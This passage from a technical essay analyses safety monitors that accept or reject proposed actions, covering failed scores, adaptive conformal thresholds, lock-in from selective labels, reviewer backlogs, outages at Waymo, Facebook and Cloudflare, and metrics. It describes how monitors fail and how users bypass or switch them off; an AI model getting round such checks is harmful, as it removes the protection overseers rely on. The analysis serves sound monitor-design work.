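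Chow also showed how errors fall as rejections rise. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the returns diminish. If the threshold is 20%, lowering it slightly rejects actions that each have about a 20% chance of being bad, so 100 more rejections stop about 20 bad actions. At a threshold of 2%, 100 more rejections stop only about 2.

### When no threshold meets the limit

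Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are bad, $u$ the unsafe acceptance rate and $r$ the over-rejection rate at some threshold. The bad share of accepted actions is

$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi u}{\pi u + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

In normal operation $\pi = 0.1$, $u = 0.02$ and $r = 0.05$, which gives 0.23%.

Suppose a fault makes the score independent of the truth. For example, the monitor might look up each database replica in an inventory that has started returning some other replica's record. Good and bad actions then get low scores equally often, so $u = 1-r$ at every threshold. These terms cancel, and the formula reduces to $\pi$, or 10%. Accepting half of all actions lets through 450 good ones and 50 bad ones an hour, and accepting 1% lets through 9 good and 1 bad. An operator who has promised that at most 1% of accepted actions will be bad can keep the promise only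 by accepting nothing.

When the monitor rejects every action, the error rate among accepted cases is zero divided by zero, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines this rate only when coverage is above zero. A complete stop meets the limit on the error rate only because people count an empty set of accepted actions as compliant.

A limit on the unsafe acceptance rate is slightly less strict. With a blind score, that rate equals coverage, so a 1% limit lets the monitor accept 1% of all actions, or 10 an hour. Chow's diminishing returns also disappear, since every 100 extra rejections stop 10 bad actions, however strict the threshold already is.

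Coverage can also fall almost to zero when the score keeps some of its information. To keep bad actions to 1% of those accepted when 10% of proposals are bad, the monitor must be at least 11 times as likely to accept a good action as a bad one. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of good and bad actions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that in normal operation their centres are 3.7 standard deviations apart. The table gives the highest coverage any threshold can achieve under the 1% limit as a fault pushes the curves together.

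| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Good actions accepted per hour |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | 892 |
| 2 | 609 |
| 1 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 (about one a week) |
| 0 | 0 |

The scores may not reveal the fault. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos and found that its confidence changed only modestly when the number of frames was cut to a third. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that may decline cases, using synthetic data and cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the test data grew less like the training data, declining the low-confidence cases no longer left the classifiers with the easy ones. If a score that has lost its signal keeps its usual spread, the old threshold still accepts about 857 actions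 an hour, but 86 of them are bad instead of 2. The monitor starts rejecting everything only later, when someone rechecks the threshold against the limit.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observed such stops in practice with small language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story or the intent behind a bank customer's message. The system answers only if a risk score falls below a threshold that has passed a statistical test on calibration data. One score, which measured only how far an input lay from familiar data, ranked wrong answers as riskier than right ones 54% of the time with the smaller model and 50% with the larger, where 50% is chance. When the error rate was limited to 5% or 10%, no threshold for this score passed the test, and the system declined every input. At a limit of 20%, it answered some inputs. This fits the derivation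 for the larger model, which was wrong on only about 9% of familiar inputs and so would have met the limit even if it had answered all of them.

Another score ranked answers mostly backwards, rating wrong answers as riskier than correct ones only 20% to 25% of the time. The system again declined everything at the 5% and 10% limits. It did so because it used the score in the wrong direction, not because the score lacked information about errors. With its sign reversed, the same score would have ranked errors about as well as the best scores in the study.

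Their main design also stopped almost completely at the 5% limit, but because the calibration set was too small. On data unlike the calibration data, it answered no inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger, and Saeed and colleagues call its record of zero violations "vacuous". The score still ranked errors fairly well, but with 60 to 350 answered cases, a threshold could pass the test only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. An operator who sees a complete stop therefore cannot assume that the signal is gone, since a longer calibration run might be enough to get the system answering again.

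Theorists have written definitions that let a system stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) recounts that earlier hardness results imply that a guarantee covering every possible change in the data must either assume something about the change or let the system abstain. One family of methods from 2024 may reject the entire new data set.

### When a complete stop is the right decision

A fixed limit takes no account of what the blocked work is worth. Let $C_A$ be the loss from accepting a bad action and $C_R$ the loss from rejecting a good one, and let $p$ be the probability that an action is bad, given everything the operator knows. Accepting it costs $pC_A$ on average, and rejecting it costs $(1-p)C_R$. Accepting is the better choice when

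$$pC_A \le (1-p)C_R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \le \frac{C_R}{C_A+C_R}$$

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses the same rule to decide whether a factory process is good enough to approve.

With a blind score, $p$ is 10% for every action, so the rule treats them all the same. It rejects everything if $C_A$ is more than nine times $C_R$ and accepts everything if it is less. No intermediate setting does better than the better of these two extremes. For example, accepting a random half of the actions gives an expected loss halfway between theirs.

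The next table assumes that blocking a good action costs $10 and shows the hourly loss for two kinds of bad action.

| Policy | A bad action costs $1,000 | A bad action costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | $2,450 | $550 |
| Blind monitor, accept everything | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Blind monitor, complete stop | $9,000 | $9,000 |

If a bad action costs $1,000, a complete stop is the right response to the fault because it saves $91,000 an hour compared with accepting everything. It still costs $6,550 an hour more than a working monitor. Stopping can therefore be the correct decision for a monitor that can't tell good actions from bad, even though the system has failed by not having one that can. If a bad action costs only $50, the operator should let everything run, and keeping to the 1% limit loses an extra $4,000 an hour.

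The rule treats rejecting a bad action as free. This is wrong if a person reviews every rejected action, because the review costs the same whether the action is good or bad. Chow's version of the rule fits that case better. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives its threshold, which depends on the extra cost of a rejection divided by the extra cost of an error, both measured relative to a correct decision. If a review costs $5, a correct acceptance costs nothing and a bad action costs $1,000, the monitor should send an action to review when its chance of being bad exceeds 0.5%.

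Both versions depend on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification* notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if these are known exactly, which never happens in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimates can make a different set of thresholds better. A shared fault makes such errors extreme. The monitor may still report a 0.2% risk for actions whose true risk is 10%, and the cost rule will accept them because it uses the reported figure.

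Suppose an operator suspects a fault, and let $q$ be the probability that the score no longer carries any signal. An action that the monitor would normally accept then has a probability of about $0.1q + 0.0023(1-q)$ of being bad. If accepting a bad action loses $1,000 and rejecting a good one loses $10, an action should be accepted only when that probability is at most 0.99%, and it passes that level once $q$ exceeds about 8%. At these losses, stopping is cheaper even when the operator is 90% sure that the monitor works, at least until someone can check it.

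### Adaptive conformal inference

Some conformal prediction methods adjust the threshold automatically as outcomes arrive. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set is designed to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time. Researchers in this field call that share coverage, which is different from coverage in the running example. For a monitor, the possible answers are "good" and "bad". It can run an action if the set contains only "good", but should reject if the set contains both, because neither answer has been ruled out. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) similarly argues that a system making engineering predictions needs a way to abstain once its intervals are too wide to guide a decision.

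Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that tracks a single number, the working level $\alpha_t$. A lower level produces larger sets and so more rejections. After each step, the method checks whether the set contained the true answer and updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise.

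With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.0095 and each error-free step raises it by 0.0005. If the level starts at 0.05 and a fault causes a run of errors, the level is 0.0025 after five errors and −0.007 after six. When the level is below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so the monitor rejects every action. Such a set always contains the correct answer, so $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 0 and the level begins to rise. It returns to zero after 14 error-free steps, and another 100 would return it to 0.05.

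Gibbs and Candès prove that if feedback is immediate, the level never falls below $-\gamma$. With these settings, a complete stop can last at most 20 steps, or a little over a minute at 1,000 actions an hour. They also prove that the average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. After $T$ steps from this starting point, the gap is at most $96/T$, so the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after 9,600 actions, or nearly ten hours. In their test on stock volatility, a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept its error rate close to the target.

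The guarantee is an average over the whole stream, so it is weaker than it may look for a monitor. A 5% error rate allows 50 errors in 1,000 actions, and all 50 could be accepted bad actions, half of all the bad actions in the hour. To guarantee no more than 2 bad acceptances an hour in the long run, the operator would need a target of 0.2%. With the same step size, a single error would push the level from 0.002 to about −0.008, and the monitor would reject the next 399 actions before the level returned to zero. A smaller step size would shorten these stops but slow the response to a real fault. The method also counts a misfiled ticket and a deleted database as one error each. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) extends it to control the cost of violations as well as their frequency.

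Large steps can produce a good average error rate by making the method stop often. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applied the method to Amazon's share price with a target error rate of 10%. Raising the step size from 0.005 to 0.1 kept the error rate very close to the target, but only because the method frequently returned infinite sets, which are equivalent to a complete stop. At the larger step size, two errors in a row are enough to take the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next eight steps give infinite sets. The method loses its guarantee if infinite sets are forbidden.

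Late outcomes can make a stop much longer. Suppose 50 consecutive errors happen before the first one reaches the update, and the software then lowers the same working level for all 50. The level falls to $0.05 - 50 \times 0.0095 = -0.425$ and takes 850 steps to return to zero. At 1,000 actions an hour, a three-minute fault would stop the system for 51 minutes and block about 765 good actions.

Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version that avoids this overshoot. With a delay of 50 steps, the update amounts to using 50 separate levels in rotation, each adjusted only for its own errors. A run of 50 errors lowers each level once, from 0.05 to 0.0405, and the system never stops. However, the update responds slowly to a longer fault. All 50 levels fall below zero only after 300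 consecutive errors, and they then need about 700 steps to recover because each moves once every 50 steps. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the delay. The system would need up to 480,000 actions, or 20 days, to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target.

### Lock-in through missing outcomes

In the method's standard form, the working level rises while the monitor is rejecting everything, even though no new information has arrived. The monitor therefore starts accepting again on schedule, whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. If the fault persists, the monitor makes more errors, goes back to rejecting everything and repeats the cycle, with errors on about one step in 20.

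A monitor that requires evidence before reopening has the opposite problem. Suppose it requires 300 error-free outcomes. If outcomes come only from actions that run, a complete stop produces none, and the monitor never reopens. This is *lock-in*, in which a monitor's own rejections prevent the outcomes required to recalibrate it. A conformal monitor can have a related problem while its level is above zero. If its set contains only "bad", it blocks the action, which may leave no way to check whether the set was wrong.

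Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and a related problem in medicine to 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirmed only for selected patients. Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court can observe whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not what a detained one would have done.

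*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves by example that retraining on accepted cases alone can push a model as far as possible from the right one. In lending terms, every applicant in the example would repay. Ninety percent of them have the feature $x=-1$ and 10% have $x=1$. The model has one parameter $\theta$, which lies between 0 and some maximum, and it accepts applicants for whom $\theta x \ge 0$. If $\theta$ starts above zero, only the 10% get loans. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises $\theta$ to its maximum, which also raises the predicted probability that the other 90% would default. Retraining on complete records would set $\theta$ to zero and accept everyone. A monitor in this position would reject 90% of good actions, but its record of accepted actions would show no errors.

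Lock-in can also affect a few kinds of action while the rest of the system runs normally. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a gate that learns only from the actions it allows. If the gate wrongly assigns a low value to a type of action, it suppresses that type, never observes the result and never corrects the value. The paper proposes giving every candidate action some minimum chance of running. Adding randomness to the ranking doesn't achieve this if a hard cut-off still excludes everything below it.

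In the running example, letting a random 1% of actions through during a complete stop would produce 10 outcomes an hour, about 9 good and 1 bad. After a day the operator would have about 216 good outcomes and 24 bad ones, probably enough to see whether the score separates them again. This would allow half as many bad actions as normal operation does, which is reasonable only if a bad action does little damage. The method is therefore hardest to use in systems with the strongest reasons to stop.

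Statistical corrections don't remove the need to accept some actions. The methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can recover exact answers from selective data, but they assume overlap, meaning every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. No kind of case meets that assumption when the monitor rejects everything. Valdrighi and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on the unknown outcomes of rejected cases and train against the worst case within those bounds. In their lending experiments, this performed almost as well as training with complete records. But their limit on the resulting error grows with the share of cases rejected and the width of the bounds, so the guarantee is weakest when the monitor rejects everything and there is no information about the outcomes.

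Whether lock-in occurs depends largely on the fallback. If a person reviews each rejected action and records a verdict, the complete stop yields 1,000 labels an hour instead of 143, provided the reviewers can keep up. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of this kind, with safety monitoring of language models as one example. The monitor either decides a case itself and gets no feedback, or passes the case to a person or a stronger model and receives the correct answer. It therefore gets the least feedback when it accepts everything. To prevent this, the paper's method escalates a small random share of cases, which lets it estimate how every possible threshold would have performed. Over a million actions it escalates about 1%, or 10 an hour in the running example.

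Reviewers can supply only some kinds of label. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if the decision-maker accepts. A reviewer can check a blocked email for personal information, but nobody can observe whether a blocked database failover would have restored service, because it never ran. A monitor that checks the content of actions can therefore be recalibrated from human review during a stop, while one that predicts their consequences needs simulations, old cases or a few real trials.

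## What a complete stop costs

A complete stop sends every action to the fallback at once. If the fallback is human review, reviewers may keep some work moving, but the operator will probably have hired only enough to handle a working monitor's rejections.

### The review backlog

In normal operation, the monitor in the running example sends 143 rejected actions an hour to reviewers. Suppose the reviewers can clear 200 an hour, and a shared fault makes the monitor reject every action for three hours. All 3,000 actions proposed in that time go to review, the reviewers clear 600, and 2,400 are still waiting when the monitor recovers. New rejections keep arriving at 143 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 57 an hour and takes about 42 hours to clear.

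For a stop that lasts $T$ hours, the clearing time in hours is

$$\frac{(1000-200)\,T}{200-143} \approx 14\,T$$

The backlog from each hour of a complete stop therefore takes about 14 hours to clear. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a new case's wait is the number of cases in the backlog divided by 200.

| Hours since the stop began | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
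| 1 | 800 | 4 hours |
| 3 (monitor recovers) | 2,400 | 12 hours |
| 24 | about 1,200 | 6 hours |
| 45 | almost none | almost none |

About 6,000 cases join this queue after the monitor has recovered, twice as many as the stop sent to review. These are ordinary rejections that reviewers would normally handle promptly.

A delay becomes a loss when an action is useful only for a limited time. Suppose good actions expire after four hours. Reviewers reach the cases from the stop's first hour in time, but all those that arrive in the next 30 hours wait too long. About 3,060 good actions expire, more than the 2,700 that the stop blocked. Once the monitor recovers, reviewers could avoid much of this loss by taking the newest cases first and discarding expired ones.

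The clearing time is also very sensitive to the monitor's settings. After an incident, an operator may make the monitor stricter. If the over-rejection rate rises from 5% to 12%, the monitor sends 206 cases an hour to review, more than the reviewers can clear, so the backlog grows indefinitely. Retries also lengthen the clearing time. If an agent proposes every blocked action a second time during the stop, 6,000 cases arrive instead of 3,000, and the backlog takes 95 hours to clear unless software removes the duplicates.

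The reviewers could try to keep up by working faster. To clear 1,000 cases an hour, a team of ten that normally spends three minutes on each case would have to spend 36 seconds. They would probably make more mistakes, and they would have less time to consult a source other than the record that caused the monitor's error.

Compared with normal operation, the stop itself prevents only 6 bad acceptances, and a small loss of reviewer accuracy would cancel that gain. The reviewers see about 4,400 bad actions in the 45 hours from the start of the stop until the backlog clears, so the gain disappears if haste raises the share they approve by 0.14 percentage points. The gain is larger compared with a blind monitor that keeps its old threshold, which would accept about 258 bad actions in three hours. The reviewers' error rate would then have to rise by about 6 percentage points to cancel it.

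### Waymo's stalled cars, December 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco provide a well-documented example of overloaded reviewers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

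In a timeline filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that lights began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., it began recalling some cars to depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall cars. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

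Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as heavy traffic. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, probably confused stops with vehicles when it stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area.

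An overload caused the delays. The cars were waiting for verdicts that came late, and until a verdict came the effect was the same as a rejection, though nobody had judged the crossings unsafe. The stoppage was also far from complete, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

Waymo had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covered a city hearing in March 2026. If it had the same number in December, and a tenth of the 829 cars had asked for help at once, there would have been more requests than operators. Such a small team can serve a large fleet when cars need help at different times. A blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, so a shared fault can defeat the human fallback just as it defeats a panel of monitors.

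The delays also affected the people trying to get the cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in confirmation requests. Waymo's accounts describe slower answers but give no figures for wrong ones, so they are evidence that overload delays review but not that it makes reviewers less accurate.

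Outside experts disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued for having backup remote operators for catastrophic failures, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said less human involvement would be safer, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

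A high share of the stops ended with the car driving on, which suggests that few of the cars faced a lasting obstacle. This gives Riggs some support, but it doesn't show that the cars could have crossed safely when they first stopped. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show this either, because they exclude the cases in which a car was still waiting.

Waymo's main technical change was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information about dark traffic lights, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out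 of power. That stall wasn't caused by a blackout, so it doesn't show that the blackout changes failed.

### Facebook's name servers, October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when staff ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. Facebook (2021) reported that an auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

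Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, then made the outage worse. Each one tests whether it can reach the data centres, and if it can't, it withdraws the route by which the rest of the internet finds it. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, because the other sites can still answer. But when the backbone went down, every site failed the test at once and withdrew its routes, even though the name servers were still running.

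Engineers had deliberately programmed the servers to withdraw, although the test checked a network connection rather than a proposed action. Each server's response was reasonable given the information it had, but none checked whether any other server would remain. Some load balancers avoid this problem by ignoring a health check when too many machines fail it at once.

In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx measured the outage from Cloudflare, which runs a public service for looking up domain names. The name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and returned about five and a half hours later, at 21:20. Apps and people kept retrying, so name-lookup services around the world had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual. A stopped system can therefore create far more work for its fallback than the one extra retry per action in the backlog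 example.

It is unclear how much of the damage the withdrawal caused. In *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Herrin (2021) argued that the withdrawal made no difference to outside users, because the service was already down once the data centres lost contact with each other. On his account, Facebook's internal name servers, which almost everything inside the company depended on, followed a similar rule and stopped answering when their data might be out of date.

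If Herrin is right, failing closed did most of its damage by slowing the repair. Facebook's account partly supports this. The loss of its name service broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate, and they had to go to the data centres in person. Physical security measures delayed them there, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

Restarting was risky too. Power use had reportedly fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers brought the load back gradually, which they had practised in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline. Facebook said afterwards that it would improve testing and look for ways to simulate the loss of the entire backbone, but it announced no change to the rule that made the name servers withdraw.

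### Cloudflare's bot scores, November 2025

Cloudflare also sits between many websites and their visitors and blocks malicious traffic. One of its products scores each request to indicate whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent it. The model behind the score reads a file of features, the traits it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file across its network every few minutes.

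Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made the query that built the feature file return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the file's length. The software normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software they used.

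The newer version crashed because it could not handle an oversized file. This was a programming error, not a decision to fail closed. Both people and bots got error pages when they visited the websites behind it. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers whose rules used the score to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors, while customers without such rules noticed nothing.

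Of the failures in these three outages, the older software's is the most like the blind monitor of the previous section. Its score carried no information, and the customer's fixed rule turned that score into a rejection. If the faulty value had been at the other end of the scale, the same rule would presumably have let the bots in. The stop therefore depended on which value the software happened to produce, and nobody had weighed the harm of blocking against the harm of accepting.

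Cloudflare's login service, Access, also failed for most users. People already logged in could continue, but every failed login ended at an error page, so nobody got into a protected application without authentication. Cloudflare's email security product lost one of its sources of information and detected spam less accurately, but it kept processing mail.

The fault was hard to identify because it came and went. At first, only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so the file sent to the network every five minutes could be good or bad. The engineers initially suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored a good one by 14:30, a little over three hours after the outage began at about 11:20. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

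After the repair, a backlog of login attempts, including repeated ones, also overwhelmed Cloudflare's control panel from about 14:40 to 15:30. Engineers cleared it by increasing the number of requests the system could handle at once. The backlog in the running example lasts much longer because it is much harder to add trained human reviewers in under an hour than to add software capacity.

In May, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced the end of a reliability project. If Cloudflare's software can't read a new configuration, it now uses the last good version where possible, a policy the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, each product fails open or fails closed, depending on whether reduced service would be better than none. For a file that changes every few minutes, keeping the previous version should do little harm at first, although the bot-detection model will gradually miss more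 new kinds of bot.

### Lost benefit, harm from inaction and bypassing

A complete stop can do three kinds of harm. The most obvious is *lost benefit*, the value of the good actions that don't run. In the running example, a three-hour stop blocks 2,565 good actions that would otherwise have run. Some of these are only delayed, and the fallback affects how many. People who could not reach Facebook could post the next day, but a shop that lost its website for three hours may have lost those sales permanently.

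*Harm from inaction* is damage that the blocked action would have prevented, or that the stopped system causes. In San Francisco, stopped Waymo cars harmed people who had no connection with the company. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.

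Lost benefit rises roughly steadily with the length of a stop, but this kind of harm doesn't. A car that blocks an empty street for an hour may do no harm, while one that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes may contribute to a death. The number of rejected actions is therefore a poor measure of this harm. Facebook's outage caused a similar problem inside the company because it disabled the internal tools that could have shortened it.

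The third cost is that *users switch the monitor off* or route their work around it. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, reports that some Cloudflare customers moved their websites off its network during the outage so that visitors could reach them. Those websites lost the firewall that had been blocking common attacks. Other customers wanted to leave but couldn't, because they were unable to reach Cloudflare's control panel or also relied on the company for their domain names.

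Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, estimated that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. If he is right, some stayed off Cloudflare for longer than the outage, which lasted less than six hours from start to final repair. Turner also noted that attackers could see from public address records which sites had left. He feared that developers had neglected flaws in their own software because Cloudflare's firewall caught the attacks.

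This is good evidence that users bypass a stopped monitor, but weak evidence of the harm that follows. The eight-hour figure is one researcher's estimate. A company that Turner was advising logged far more traffic than usual and was still trying to determine how much of it was malicious. The article reports no confirmed break-in.

In the running example, a complete stop prevents only 2 bad actions an hour compared with normal operation, so a little bypassing undoes the benefit. If users send 2% of all proposals around the monitor, and these contain the usual share of bad ones, 2 bad actions an hour run anyway. At 10%, 10 run. The monitor's unsafe acceptance rate stays at zero because it never handles the actions that bypass it. Even with this bypassing, far fewer bad actions run than with a blind monitor that keeps its old threshold.

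A bypass can also last longer than the fault. If a team turns the monitor off for eight hours to get through a three-hour stop, 800 bad actions run, as many as in 400 hours of normal operation. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested that organisations affected by the Cloudflare outage ask which protections they had turned off, who had approved the changes, and whether they had a plan to reverse them.

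### Stopping before an irreversible action

The case for stopping is strongest when nobody can undo the action. A blocked deletion can still run later, when people know more, but a wrong one may permanently destroy a company's records. Suppose a bad deletion costs $1 million and blocking a good one costs $10. Under the cost rule from the previous section, the operator should allow a deletion only if the chance that it is bad is below 0.001%. A monitor with a shared fault can't establish that the chance is that low, so it should block every deletion until someone repairs it.

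This argument assumes that the delay is reversible, and it justifies stopping only the actions that are hard to undo. If the same system also files tickets and drafts emails, a fault in the monitor is not enough reason to block those too.

Facebook's auditing tool is the clearest example of a check that should have been strict. A command that can disconnect every data centre is rare and extremely damaging, and postponing a capacity check by a day would have done almost no harm. The argument for strictness is much weaker for the name servers' withdrawal, because an incorrect answer about an address does temporary harm, and the withdrawal removed a service that engineers needed for repairs. Facebook defended the physical security that slowed its engineers, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This is reasonable, since an intruder could steal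 data that nobody can get back, but Facebook did not estimate the harm from either slower recovery or weaker security.

Cloudflare's refusal of unverified logins also fits the argument. A user who can't log in can try again later, whereas an impostor who gets in may copy private files. Blocking ordinary readers of a public website when the bot score fails is harder to justify, because one visit from a bot usually does little damage. A site facing automated password guessing might still reasonably close its login page and leave the rest open.

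Waymo's case is the most difficult because both driving on and stopping could kill someone. A car that enters a dark intersection at the wrong moment may hit a pedestrian, so it is sensible to pause for a few seconds and ask for confirmation. But a car stopped in a traffic lane for several minutes may delay an ambulance, and the harm can be as irreversible as that of a collision. When Waymo suspended its service, it told the cars to pull over and park where they could. A parked car still doesn't get its passenger home, but it is much less likely to block a fire engine than one stopped in the middle of an intersection.

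## How to measure a monitor so that total rejection does not look good

If an operator tracks only the unsafe acceptance rate, an hour in which the monitor rejects everything gets a perfect score. Most other common metrics penalise total rejection, but some do so only if the test includes enough good actions. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that an evaluation should establish that the system never reaches a dangerous state, that it stays available for its work, and that the monitor fits the available time and hardware. A monitor that rejects everything would fail this evaluation because it leaves the system unavailable.

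### Common metrics during a complete stop

The table applies seven metrics to the running example, with 900 good and 100 bad actions an hour.

| Metric | Normal operation | Complete stop | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acceptance rate | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Over-rejection rate | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Bad share of accepted actions | 0.23% | undefined | 10% |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 10% | 90% |
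| F1 for catching bad actions | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.965 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's index | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

F1 combines precision, the share of rejected actions that were bad, with recall, the share of bad actions that the monitor rejected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{bad rejected}}{2 \times \text{bad rejected} + \text{good rejected} + \text{bad accepted}}$$

A complete stop rejects 100 bad actions and 900 good ones, so its F1 is 200/1,100, or 0.18. That score is low, as it should be, but only because 90% of the actions are good. On a test set of 80 bad actions and 40 good ones, the same policy scores 160/200, or 0.80. The working monitor would score about 0.98 on that set, so its lead over rejecting everything would shrink from 0.63 to 0.18. On a test set that contains only bad actions, rejecting everything has an F1 of 1.

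Accuracy has the same weakness. The complete stop gets 10% of verdicts right in the running example and 67% on the set with 80 bad actions. Accuracy is also a poor guide when bad actions are rare, since accepting everything in the running example gets 90% right.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the good actions accepted and the bad actions rejected. Youden's index is the sum of those shares minus 1, which equals $1-u-r$, where $u$ is the unsafe acceptance rate and $r$ the over-rejection rate. Neither metric depends on the mix of good and bad actions, and both give a monitor that rejects everything the same value as a coin toss. This makes them good for detecting when a monitor's verdicts carry no information. However, an operator also needs to know whether an index of zero comes from accepting every action or rejecting every action, and neither metric shows this.

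### A score with two constant policies as baselines

A simple score that includes the stakes gives 1 point for each good action that runs, subtracts $L$ points for each bad action that runs, and gives 0 for a rejection. $L$ is the number of good actions needed to offset one bad action. In an hour, the working monitor scores $855-2L$, accepting everything scores $900-100L$, and rejecting everything scores 0.

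| Loss from a bad action, $L$ | Working monitor | Accept everything | Complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 854.6 | 880 | 0 |
| 5 | 845 | 400 | 0 |
| 100 | 655 | −9,100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1,145 | −99,100 | 0 |

The monitor is better than both accepting everything and stopping completely if $L$ is between about 0.46 and 427.5. If a bad action matters less than that, the operator would do better to remove the monitor, and if it matters more, to stop the system or find a stricter monitor. If a bad database deletion costs \$1 million and blocking a good one costs \$10, then $L = 100{,}000$. The monitor is far too lenient for such deletions, although its Youden's index of 0.93 looks excellent.

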